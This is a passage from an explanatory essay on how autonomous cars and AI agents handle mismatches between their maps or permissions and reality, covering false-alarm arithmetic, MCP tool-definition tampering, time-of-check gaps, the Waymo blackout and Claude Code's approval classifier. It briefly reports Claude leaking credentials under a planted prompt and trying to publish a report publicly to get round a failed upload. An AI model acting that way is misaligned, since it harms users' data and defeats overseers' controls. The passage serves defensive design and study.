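Even a fairly accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if changes are rare. Suppose a car uses Lambert and Hays's best network and makes one judgement for each 30 m tile it enters. At their encounter rate of 0.0055 per cent, a million tiles give these results:

| | Changed tiles | Unchanged tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 55 | 999,945 |
| Alarm | 40 | 259,986 |
| No alarm | 15 | 739,959 |

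False alarms outnumber true ones by about 6,500 to 1. The car would get a false alarm about every 115 m, and it would hardly move if it stopped for each one.

A changed tile is about 2.8 times (0.72/0.26) as likely to cause an alarm as an unchanged one, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a change by 2.8. Those odds start at about 1 to 18,000, so a single alarm raises them only to about 1 to 6,500. The detector wrongly flags about one in four unchanged tiles. To have one false alarm for each true one while still catching 72 per cent of changes, it could wrongly flag only about one in 25,000.

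The encounter rate leaves out temporary changes. Even if including them made mismatches 100 times as common, there would still be about 65 false alarms for each true one.

### Repeated passes and shared errors

An operator with many cars can combine their evidence. Suppose 30 cars pass a tile, and the operator acts only if at least 20 of them raise an alarm. If the cars' errors are independent, this rule flags about 81 per cent of changed tiles but only three or four unchanged tiles in a million. For the million tiles above, it correctly flags about 44 tiles and wrongly flags fewer than five.

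In practice, the errors are not independent, because the cars run the same software and pass the same trees, shadows and worn paint. If one unchanged tile in 1,000 contains something that misleads the detector every time, such as the faint outline of an old crosswalk, that adds 1,000 false alarms per million tiles. This makes about 23 false alarms for each true one. Sending more cars doesn't help, but a different kind of sensor or a person who looks at the pictures might.

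Repeated passes also do little to protect the first car that arrives after a change. The rule raises an alarm only after at least 20 cars have driven through the tile, so it is better suited to keeping a fleet's map current.

A single machine can add up evidence as it approaches an object, although its successive images share even more of their errors. *FOCUS* keeps a running estimate of the odds that an object has gone or been replaced, and declares a change as soon as the odds cross a threshold. Because the estimate is updated after each observation, it has many chances to cross the threshold by luck. The method therefore records the highest odds each object reaches in runs where nothing has changed, and sets the threshold so that only an acceptable share of those peaks cross it.

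### Checking a tool against its description

Software can check some parts of its map exactly. When a user approves a tool, the client can store a hash of the tool's name, description and schema, then recompute it before each call. If even one letter has changed, the hashes will differ. According to *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, clients typically don't make this check. Its example is a tool called Daily Wallpaper that, once approved, begins to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload what it finds. The tool keeps its old name and version number, so the client doesn't ask for approval again.

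Almost every alarm from an exact comparison reflects a real change, but most of the changes are ordinary maintenance. Liu and colleagues compared the first and latest versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1 per cent. To spare users constant requests, a client could compare schemas, as Ameur and colleagues did, and ask only about changes that widen what a tool accepts. However, Kraishan found that the odds of a serious security problem were about three times as high on servers that had changed silently.

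The client also has to decide which tools to check and how often. Bharti recommends tying each approval to the exact content the user approved, and checking every server regularly. Checking only the servers that changed often in the past would miss too many changes on the others.

The main weakness of comparing definitions is that a tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways this can happen, such as an attacker adding a hidden function to the server's code or tampering with a library that the code relies on. The hash of the definition still matches in both cases, and it also matches if the description was false when the user approved it. A hash of the program itself would reveal altered code on the user's own computer, but the user usually cannot inspect the code on someone else's server.

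A client can also check what the tool does. If the tool has an output schema, the client can test each result against it. It can also make test calls and compare the answers with ones it recorded earlier. Each check leaves gaps:

| Check | A mismatch it detects | A mismatch it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Definition against the approved copy | A new argument lets the agent choose the shell | New code runs behind the same definition |
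| Result against the output schema | A price arrives as text instead of a number | The price is wrong but has the right format |
| Test calls against recorded answers | A search tool starts to return different results | A tool returns the usual answer but secretly copies the user's data |

Of these checks, only test calls can reveal that a tool's behaviour has changed when its description is unchanged and its result is valid, but they also raise false alarms. In the *ProbeID* experiment, Chen and colleagues scored how far each tool's answers had moved from the recorded ones. One tool's score rose from 0.10 after a day to the maximum of 1.00 after 55 days, although its version number never changed. A gradual rise may only mean that the data behind the tool has changed, whereas a tampered package should cause a single jump that lasts.

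On day 69, a tool that lists the folders a server may open also reached 1.00. A change on the researchers' own computer caused this, so they excluded the tool from their count, along with two that belonged to the test equipment. Otherwise, they would have reported ten changed tools instead of seven.

Some tools are unsuitable for test calls because the calls have real effects. For example, testing send_money would send money. A malicious server might also learn to recognise test calls and work correctly only during them.

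### The gap between the check and the action

A check can be correct and still be out of date by the time the agent acts. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may open a file, an attacker then makes the file's name point to a different file, and the program opens that one instead.

The gap is often long for an AI agent, because a language model may take several seconds to choose its next action. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give an example from the Forbes website. An agent looks at the page and decides where to click, but an advertisement then loads over that spot and receives the click. Let s₁ be the state of the page when the agent looks at it, s₂ the state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) the button, link or value that action a refers to in state s. The action goes wrong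 if

Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂).

The same thing can happen with a price that rises after the agent has decided to buy, or a one-time code that expires before the agent enters it. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents and found that the problem was widespread. Their safeguard records changes to the page while the model is planning. Just before the agent acts, the safeguard checks the record, and if a change could affect the action, it cancels the action and tells the user. This shortens the gap between checking the page and acting from seconds to about a tenth of a second. It cannot close the gap, because browsers give outside programs no standard way to freeze a page.

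The problem also occurs outside web pages. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined the 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, the agent reads something, such as a calendar, and later acts as if it had not changed. A detector that relied on tool descriptions found only 25 per cent of the risky sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14 per cent in the agent's own plans. Merging the two calls into a single tool worked better, cutting the average gap between reading and acting from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

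If a calendar changes at random once a minute on average, the chance of a change within 1.70 seconds is about 2.8 per cent, and within 0.07 seconds about 0.1 per cent. Shortening the gap helps less against an attacker who controls the page and can time the change. It is safer to make the check part of the action, as operating systems do for some file operations. For example, an agent could send a shop an order to buy at no more than $50, and the shop's software could check the price at the moment of sale. A price rise while the model was planning would then do no harm, but the shop has to support such orders and apply the limit honestly.

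### The Cambrian line, 2017

A check can also fail because it uses the wrong copy of the map. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, reports such a failure on a railway in Wales. The line has no lineside signals. Instead, a central computer sends each train its permission to proceed and its speed limits. These appear on a screen in the cab, and equipment on the train enforces them.

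The central computer kept temporary speed restrictions in memory that was erased by a restart. A separate system stored a copy and was supposed to reload it each time. When the central computer restarted late on 19 October 2017, the reload failed, probably because of a corrupted database, and all seven restrictions on the line were lost.

Before trains could run again, the signallers had to compare the restrictions on their control screen with a printed list. The screen showed the restrictions with green flags, which were supposed to mean that the central computer had them, so the signallers resumed the service. But the part of the software that had failed to reload the restrictions was also supposed to update the screen, which still showed data from before the restart.

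Four trains ran without the restrictions the next morning. The fourth travelled at about 80 km/h through a section where the limit was 30 km/h. The limit was meant to give people using a level crossing time to see a train coming. If they had 16 seconds' warning of a train at 30 km/h, they would have had only 6 seconds at 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The driver reported that the information on the cab screen was wrong.

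The system's designers had relied on the signallers' check because the reload system alone did not meet the required safety level. RAIB found that the check was not independent, since one software failure could both stop the reload and leave the old data on the screen. The signallers had no sign that anything was wrong. RAIB concluded that either a separate data path to the screen or a monitor on the part that failed would have prevented the loss. Simon French, the Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, said in RAIB's summary that digital railways need to detect their own failures and report them.

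The screen and the printed list matched because both showed what the signallers had entered earlier. Neither showed what the central computer was now sending to the trains, which was the only version in force. A software client would make the same mistake if it checked a tool's description in a public registry but then called a server that supplied a different description. When engineers restored the Cambrian system, they sent a test train along the line at reduced speed, and its driver confirmed that the restrictions appeared on the cab screen.

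## What should the machine do when it finds a mismatch?

The test train on the Cambrian line ran at reduced speed because the engineers had not yet confirmed that it would receive the right limits. Continuing with less freedom is one response to a suspected mismatch. A machine can also stop, ask a person, or trust its sensors over the map. Each response suits different conditions:

| Response | Safest when | How it can go wrong |
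|---|---|---|
| Stop or refuse | Doing nothing is safe | A car stops on a level crossing |
| Ask a person | Someone well informed can answer before the wait becomes dangerous | Nobody answers, or the person approves without looking |
| Continue with less freedom | The remaining actions are safe whether or not the map is right | A car drives slowly into deep water |
| Trust observation over the map | The sensors measure the disputed fact directly, and the map entry was only a description | A robot enters a keep-out zone because the floor looks clear |

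For a software agent, less freedom often means read-only access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that companies can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, has an intermediate setting that lets it read and write files but not delete them. The restriction has to match the danger, though. An agent with read-only access can't damage the data, but it could still leak it if it can also reach the internet.

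### Observation may take permission away but not add it

A cautious designer can combine the map with live observation through one asymmetric rule: observation may take permission away, but may not add it. Let Q be the set of actions that the machine's current observations give it no reason to avoid. The machine may then take only the actions in

P(M) ∩ Q,

which are those that both the map and the observations allow. If a car sees cones across a mapped lane, it loses permission to use the lane. If it sees a clear strip of asphalt that the map doesn't show as a lane, it gains nothing.

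The rule limits what a faulty sensor or an attacker can do. Someone with a fake stop sign can halt the car but can't send it down the sidewalk. For software agents, ToolFence's capabilities and Progent's approval rule for wider policies work similarly.

The rule has two weaknesses even when nobody interferes. It can't remove a false permission if the sensors miss the mismatch, as with the closed ramps in Phoenix. It can also leave the machine with no permitted action if the map and the observations together rule out everything. The designer therefore has to provide a fallback that is always available, such as braking gently in the lane.

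A mismatch can be harder to handle when a police officer's directions conflict with the map. Suppose a crash blocks the car's lane, and an officer waves the car across a double yellow line. The map forbids the crossing and only an observation supports it, so the car stays where it is and blocks the road. This is a false refusal, because crossing is safe and the officer has authorised it. The officer's signal is an order, but the car receives it through a camera, like any other observation, and has to recognise who is giving it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the person waving the car through a red light isn't a police officer, or if the police detour leads onto a highway the car may not use.

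Traffic lights suggest a solution. A green light is an observation that lets the car go, so a strict version of the rule would fail at every signal. A car can go on green because the designer has already given it permission to cross when the light is green. A designer could similarly let the car cross a marked line if an officer directs it to, the way is clear and it stays below 10 mph. Someone posing as an officer could then get the car across a line at low speed, but not onto a freeway.

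The police hand signals in the November 2026 recall that Rivers described were a simpler case because they only had to take permission away. The asymmetric rule already allows that, provided the car recognises the signal and keeps obeying it.

Even someone with real authority can pass on a bad instruction. In February 2026, during a security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work. One step was for Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Checking the user's identity would not have helped, because the employee was the user. A limit on which files the agent can read or which addresses it can reach would have worked, as long as a prompt could not lift it.

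### When is a stop worth its cost?

The asymmetric rule doesn't settle how strong the evidence must be before the machine gives up a permission. That depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability of a real mismatch, C(stop) the cost of stopping and C(go) the cost of wrongly going on. Stopping costs C(stop) whether or not the map is right. Going on costs C(go) only if the map is wrong, so its expected cost is p × C(go). The machine should therefore stop when

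p > C(stop) / C(go).

Suppose wrongly going on is 10,000 times as costly as stopping. The car should then stop if the chance of a mismatch is above 1 in 10,000. In the earlier base-rate example, an alarm meant a chance of about 1 in 6,500, so the car would stop at every alarm, which includes about a quarter of all unchanged places. Without an alarm, the chance was about 1 in 48,000, and the car would drive on. Counting each stop as one unit of cost, a million tiles give these totals:

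| Policy | Stops | Changed tiles where the car drives on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 55 | 550,000 |
| Stop at every alarm | 260,026 | 15 | 410,026 |
| Stop at every tile | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Stopping at every alarm does the least harm of the three options, even though nearly all the stops are needless. If a stop did twice as much harm, perhaps because another car could hit the stationary one from behind, the threshold would rise to 1 in 5,000 and the car should ignore every alarm. The best policy thus depends on the ratio between the harm of stopping and the harm of driving on, which nobody knows to within a factor of two. The ratio also varies with the type of change, since driving on is much more dangerous when the map lacks a new crosswalk than when it still shows one that the city has removed.

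Slowing down can be better than driving on or stopping. Suppose it carries a loss of 0.3 units and prevents 80 per cent of the harm from a mismatch. After an alarm, the expected loss is then about 1.5 units for driving on, 1 for stopping and 0.6 for slowing down. With these numbers, the car should slow down when the chance of a mismatch is between about 1 in 27,000 and 1 in 2,900, and stop when it is higher. Waymo's car in San Antonio may well have estimated at least a 1 per cent chance that the water ahead was too deep. If so, it should have stopped.

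Software agents face the same trade-off. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier takes the place of the person who approves each action, and blocks actions that seem to go beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives its error rates with and without a slower second check, which reviews only the actions that the first check flags:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
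|---|---|---|
| First check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removes most of the false refusals but lets more dangerous actions through. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the second check is worth having only if a missed danger costs less than about

10,000 × (8.5 − 0.4) / (17 − 6.6) ≈ 7,800

false refusals. This is a rough figure, because the rates for dangerous actions come from only 52 examples.

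A designer can also make each refusal less disruptive. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try a safer approach, so a mistaken block usually requires only one retry. A car waiting at a junction can't try again as easily. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

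### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car first requests confirmation from remote assistance and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

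Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that some signals were dark by noon, and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose well above their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96 per cent of these the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that not every stop happened at a dark signal, since some were due to ordinary congestion or other drivers. Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings therefore wouldn't give a failure rate.

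A few badly placed cars were enough to delay emergency crews. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the commission of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least three. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

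At the same hearing, Waymo said that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars. A team large enough for a normal day can be far too small in a blackout, because many cars meet mismatches at once. Suppose 800 cars each have a 1 per cent chance of needing help at any given moment, independently of one another. On average 8 need help, and the chance that more than 20 do is less than 1 in 10,000, so 20 assistants would almost always be enough. If a blackout leaves a third of the cars waiting at dark signals, about 270 need help at once.

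This also affects the cost rule, which treats the harm from stopping as fixed. One stopped car is a nuisance, but 50 can close a district to ambulances. If each car assumes the usual harm, the fleet will stop too readily when stopping is most harmful. Asking a person also amounts to stopping if nobody answers. A car therefore needs a time limit on its requests and a safe action it can take without a reply, such as turning into a side street to park.

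Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and was adapting them to a larger fleet. It now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there make fewer requests. One decision by a person then covers hundreds of junctions. This still fits the asymmetric rule, because the added freedom comes from the operator and not from the car's own observations. But a mistake in marking the region would affect every car inside it.

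Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. Waymo's timeline partly supports him, since almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Waymo told the city that it had not paused service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Koopman worried more about an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis might block the roads.

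Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, rejected the idea that the blackout was too rare to have planned for. California "loses power all the time", she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), she argued that the blackout showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

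The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, questions whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane has reached a safe state. Industry standards require a highly automated car to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself when it can't continue, and he wants them to set a minimum for what counts. He also notes that some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so freeing one might require moving another first. A system that handles each car's request separately could miss this. If the blackout had taken down all wireless communication, the assistants could not have helped any of the cars.

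Waymo's new alerts and blackout regions deal with dark signals, but cars can stall together for other reasons. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and again blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026.

### Users who approve almost everything

When Waymo's assistants got too many questions, they fell behind, and cars waited when they could have gone. Claude Code's users keep up by approving nearly everything, which risks the opposite error of false permissions. Anthropic reported in *How we contain Claude across products* that users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts, and gave a figure of 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

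A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous command, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9 per cent of them. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

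Anthropic was evaluating a product it sells, and the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects. The low stakes could explain why so few testers refused, but they don't easily explain the drop during a session. The classifier's advantage also applies only to this kind of user. Anthropic doesn't present auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of risky changes to important systems.

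People seem to give more thought to larger and rarer questions. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for a whole task, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of them probably rejected a plan over its design rather than its safety, but they were evidently reading it.

Sandboxing reduces the number of questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent, because actions inside the boundary are approved in advance. Users can then give more attention to the remaining prompts, although the experiment suggests that they would still miss most dangerous commands, even early in a session. Users who find the prompts tiresome may also turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses the permission checks, which gives the agent much broader permission than approving any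 of the prompts would have.

### "Forbidden" and "unknown"

A refusal also influences what the machine tries next, so it should indicate whether someone has forbidden the action or the list's author never considered it. Linux developers learned this from a fault in containers, the isolated environments in which many programs run. A Linux program uses numbered system calls to have the kernel, the core of the operating system, do things such as open a file. A container usually filters these calls through an allowlist.

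Linux added a new call, faccessat2, that checks whether a program may use a file. The standard C library, which most Linux programs rely on, tried the new call first and used an older one if it got the error code ENOSYS, meaning "not implemented". But many container filters predated the new call, and they returned EPERM, meaning "not permitted", for every unlisted call. The library treated this as the result of the file check, so it never tried the older call, which the filter would have allowed.

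In an example on Red Hat Bugzilla, the software company Red Hat's public bug tracker, a program in a container tests whether it can read an ordinary folder. It should be able to, but it reports that it can't. According to another entry, the change broke the development version of Fedora, a Linux system, inside Docker containers, as well as the automated tests of libvirt, a tool for managing virtual machines.

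A patch submitted to Docker added faccessat2 to the list, but the next new call would have caused the same problem. In *seccomp*, the programmer cyphar (2021) fixed the problem more generally in runc, a program that starts containers. Linux numbers its calls roughly in the order it adds them, so the new filter returns "not implemented" for any call numbered higher than all those on its list, because the list's author probably wrote it before that call existed. The filter still returns "not permitted" for unlisted calls with lower numbers, assuming the author left them out deliberately.

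The assumption can be wrong. On common PC processors, faccessat2 is call number 439 and process_madvise is 440. If an author lists 440 without knowing that 439 exists, the filter treats 439 as forbidden and the old fault returns. A list that recorded which version of Linux it was written for would avoid the guess, but the filter software had no way to use that information.

Answering "unknown" did not weaken the container's security. The filter blocks the new call whether it answers "unknown" or "not permitted", and the program can fall back only on a call that the list already permits. Weimer explains in proposed documentation for the Linux kernel that "not permitted" should not trigger a fallback because it is a legitimate result of a call. If a program tried another call each time the kernel denied it access to a file, real denials would mean much less.

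AI agents can make this second mistake because they are good at finding other ways to complete a task. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and its refusal messages now include instructions to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. A car also needs to distinguish an omission from a deliberate prohibition. It can request help if a lane is missing from its map, because someone may have forgotten to add the lane, but it should not try to drive around a police road closure.

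## Can the map be kept current, or done without?

A car that finds a lane missing from its map can ask for help, and it can also report the omission so that the operator corrects the map before the next car arrives. Waymo (2020) said that each car in its fleet compares its live sensor data with the stored map. If a car detects a closed road, it finds another route and automatically tells the operations centre and the other cars. The company also updates the map for lasting changes, such as a new crosswalk or an extra lane. Its mapping team checks some of the data before the rest of the fleet gets it.

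Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the current mapping system as AI-driven and continuously updated. It calls the HD map a "prior" and "another input", a kind of memory that helps in poor visibility and lets the onboard computer focus on what is new, such as a sudden detour.

### Does only the first car meet a surprise?

Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, argued in Robohub's *Robocars driving when the map is wrong* (2015) that fleet updating makes outdated maps a minor problem. Only the first connected car to reach an unreported change is surprised by it. That car reports the change, the others know at once, and staff can correct the map within minutes. He put guessed numbers on the argument:

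- Road authorities' databases list 99 per cent of construction zones before work begins.
- At 90 per cent of the others, the first car has a passenger who can point out the right path.
- An empty car can reach a remote helper 99 per cent of the time.
- A car without any help finds its own way 99.9 per cent of the time.

Multiplying the four failure rates gives 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001, so a car would give up at one construction zone in 100 million. Templeton invited readers to change the numbers, and expected that such cars would still block far fewer roads than crashes and breakdowns do.

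His calculation counts only cars that detect that they are lost. It omits cars that enter a closed lane without recognising the closure, and those cars don't send reports either. Templeton assumed that cars would at least recognise cones and "road closed" signs. But five of the Phoenix entries that NHTSA lists in the June 2026 recall happened on one day, and all seven Bay Area entries happened on another. The filing doesn't say whether the cars on either day met the same closure. If they did, the first car's encounter didn't protect the later ones. Otherwise, several cars were each the first to meet a surprise on the same day, and surprises would be more common than Templeton expected. The Phoenix closures were also planned, and his databases were supposed to cover planned closures.

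A simple model shows how much depends on recognition. Suppose each car that reaches a new closure has a chance q of recognising it, independently of the others, and n more cars arrive between the first report and the corrected map. On average (1 − q)/q cars drive in before the first report and n(1 − q) after it, so the expected number of wrong entries is

(1 − q) × (1/q + n).

If a car arrives every two minutes, the results are:

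| Chance of recognising the closure | Wrong entries if the map is right after 1 minute | Wrong entries if the map is right after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 13.5 |

The faster update prevents about three quarters of the wrong entries when cars recognise 90 per cent of closures, but less than a third when they recognise only 10 per cent. The model also overestimates the benefit, because cars that run the same software tend to share their errors. If no car recognises a closure, someone outside the fleet, such as the police or the road authority, has to report it.

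### Maps built while driving

A car could avoid outdated maps by drawing its own as it drives. In online mapping, a neural network turns camera images and laser scans into a map of the road, with lines for road edges, lane dividers and crosswalks.

Zhang, Ravichandran and colleagues tested such a network on a golf cart at the University of California, San Diego (*Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). They scored it from 0 to 100 on how well it found the real lines without adding false ones. The distance thresholds for a correctly placed line were 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, which is loose for an HD map. A network trained on nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, scored 48.8 on other scenes from that collection, but only 14.8 on a second public collection and 13.0 on the campus, where the roads, sensors and labelling rules were all different.

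Further training on campus data raised the campus score to 56.9. But to produce that data, Zhang and colleagues first had to make a detailed map of the campus, partly by hand, which is the work online mapping is meant to avoid. They also drew the training and test scenes at random from the same four areas, so the score probably overstates how well the network would do on unfamiliar streets.

They also used the network to keep a stored map up to date. Their software combines the lines from many images, compares the result with the stored map in 30 m squares, and flags the squares that differ. A person then merges the changes. In an area outside its training data, the network correctly drew a road narrowed by temporary barriers. On the other side of the same junction, orange traffic posts blocked the view and the lines came out distorted.

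Better networks should raise these scores, but they can't observe a road hidden behind a lorry or a hill. *Exploring HD Mapping that Scales* (Bateman, Xu and colleagues, 2024) names sensor range and field of view as the main limits of online maps. A network can predict that a lane continues behind the lorry, and will often be right, but a stored map may hold a measurement from a day when the lorry wasn't there. Waymo's 2020 post describes a car approaching a junction where the map shows that vehicles on the cross street have a stop sign, which may be hard to read from the side. If one of those vehicles is going too fast to stop, the car can respond early.

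Sensors may also miss a legal rule. San Francisco has "Safety Zones" where passengers get on and off buses and streetcars. If a bus has stopped near one and no sign says otherwise, a car may not pass it at more than 10 mph. Waymo put these zones in its map. A car without an HD map could learn to recognise the zones, but it would still have to know that it was in San Francisco and what the law there requires, and a list of local laws with the places where they apply is itself a simple map.

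Nuro tested a compromise, a network that uses both a map and sensor data, by giving it maps from 2020 and sensor data from 2023. After small changes, such as a slightly altered kerb, its output was at least as accurate as the old map. After large ones, such as a rebuilt junction or a new median, it had difficulty rejecting the old layout or produced a confused result. Bateman and colleagues think the old map was right so often during training that the network learned to rely on it over the sensors. A designer who wants to avoid a hard prior can therefore still end up with something close to one.

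### The dispute over HD maps

Waymo still defends HD maps. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that better AI cannot fully make up for inadequate sensing or missing HD maps. Waymo also says the maps let it validate its cars for a new area sooner, so it can carry riders without a driver from the first trip.

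Several rivals use "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Axios names Wayve, Waabi and Tesla, which relies on cameras alone. Wayve's system works "without relying on traditional HD maps or hand-coded rules", according to Uber (2026), which offers rides in Wayve's cars. The case for this approach is partly financial. Bateman and colleagues, whose company had used HD maps for years, wrote that the maps are slow and expensive to build and maintain, and that in areas with little traffic the business may never earn back the cost.

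Waymo has the stronger driving record, but that doesn't show whether its map is the reason. Its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla's robotaxis have driven more than 10 million autonomous miles, though Tesla did not make clear whether that total includes supervised driving. Waymo also has laser scanners, radar and a head start of many years, any of which could explain its lead.

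Wayve (2026) says its software drove in more than 500 cities in one year without prior training in them. This is good evidence that a car can find its way without a detailed local map, but weaker evidence that it can do so safely with nobody ready to take over. Wayve's public service in London opened in early September 2026 with fewer than 20 cars and a licensed operator in each, according to Reuters' *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (2026).

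The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the company's main AI model produces HD maps from sensor data, though it does not explain how these relate to the stored map. Templeton had pointed out ten years earlier that any software able to draw a correct map while driving could also draw one in advance, with several scans from different angles, unlimited computing time and people to check the result. Progress in online mapping therefore makes stored maps cheaper to produce as well as less necessary.

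### A geofence without an HD map

A company can stop using a detailed map to perceive the road and still use a simpler one to decide where its cars may go. When Tesla's Robotaxi service opened in Houston in April 2026, it covered about 25 square miles, according to Electrek (2026). The Austin service area had grown from 20 to roughly 245 square miles in nearly a year. In December 2026, Kothari reported that Tesla was extending the Austin area to the suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. The extension changed where the cars were allowed to go without making the roads there any easier for them to see.

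The University of Cambridge Department of Engineering says Wayve's approach moves beyond both HD maps and geofenced domains. But The Next Web's *Uber opens a London waitlist for Wayve robotaxis* reports that Uber and Wayve plan to use Level 4 vehicles, which by definition drive themselves only within a defined area, so the service will have a boundary even though the software may not need one to drive. Regulators can also impose boundaries. To obey California's emergency geofencing messages, a company needs a map good enough to locate an address and direct its cars away from it, however its software perceives the road.

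A company may publish a different boundary from the one it enforces. Fred Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'* that the creator of Robotaxi Tracker, a website that follows the service, says Tesla's published Houston map includes downtown places the cars won't serve. If so, the cars may be following their own map correctly while riders rely on a wrong one.

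### Two substitutes for a fixed allowlist

Designers of software agents can also do without a permanent map of what is allowed. One way is to write a new policy for each task, as Tsai and Bagdasarian propose in *Contextual Agent Security: A Policy for Every Purpose* (2025). In their example, deleting an email may be right or wrong depending on what it contains and whether the user wants to clear out junk or erase sensitive messages, so a fixed rule for the delete tool can't suit every case. When the user makes a request, their framework, Conseca, generates a policy based on the context, in a form that a person can check.

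The other way is to have a model judge each action when the agent proposes it, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Both approaches have published error rates. Progent is an example of the approach that uses policies written for each task. When a model wrote Progent's policies, 1 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent finished 3 fewer of 97 tasks. Auto mode with both checks allowed 17 per cent of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones.

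These figures don't show which approach is safer, because they come from different tests and count different things. The 17 per cent is also based on so few examples that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

The false-alarm rate applies to every harmless action, so mistaken blocks add up over a long session. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, 200 harmless actions carry a 55 per cent chance of at least one mistaken block, if the errors are independent. With the first check alone, at 8.5 per cent, there would be about 17, close to the limit of 20 at which the software stops the agent and prompts the user. This helps explain why Anthropic accepted more missed dangers to get fewer false alarms.

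The two approaches also fail for different reasons. An attacker can't influence a policy written before the agent reads any outside text, and the policy produces the same result for the same call every time. But its author has to foresee what the task will need, and in the *Sapien* tests the model writing the list often left out the email tool. A judge evaluates each action in context, so it doesn't need that foresight. If the context includes text from an attacker, though, it may sway the judge as well as the agent.

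A designer can combine the policy and the judge by letting the first set the outer limit and the second refuse actions within it. This is the asymmetric rule again, with the judge's opinion in place of the car's sensors. A mistaken judge could block useful work or miss a dangerous action that the policy allows, but it could not allow anything the policy forbids.

### Who may change the map?

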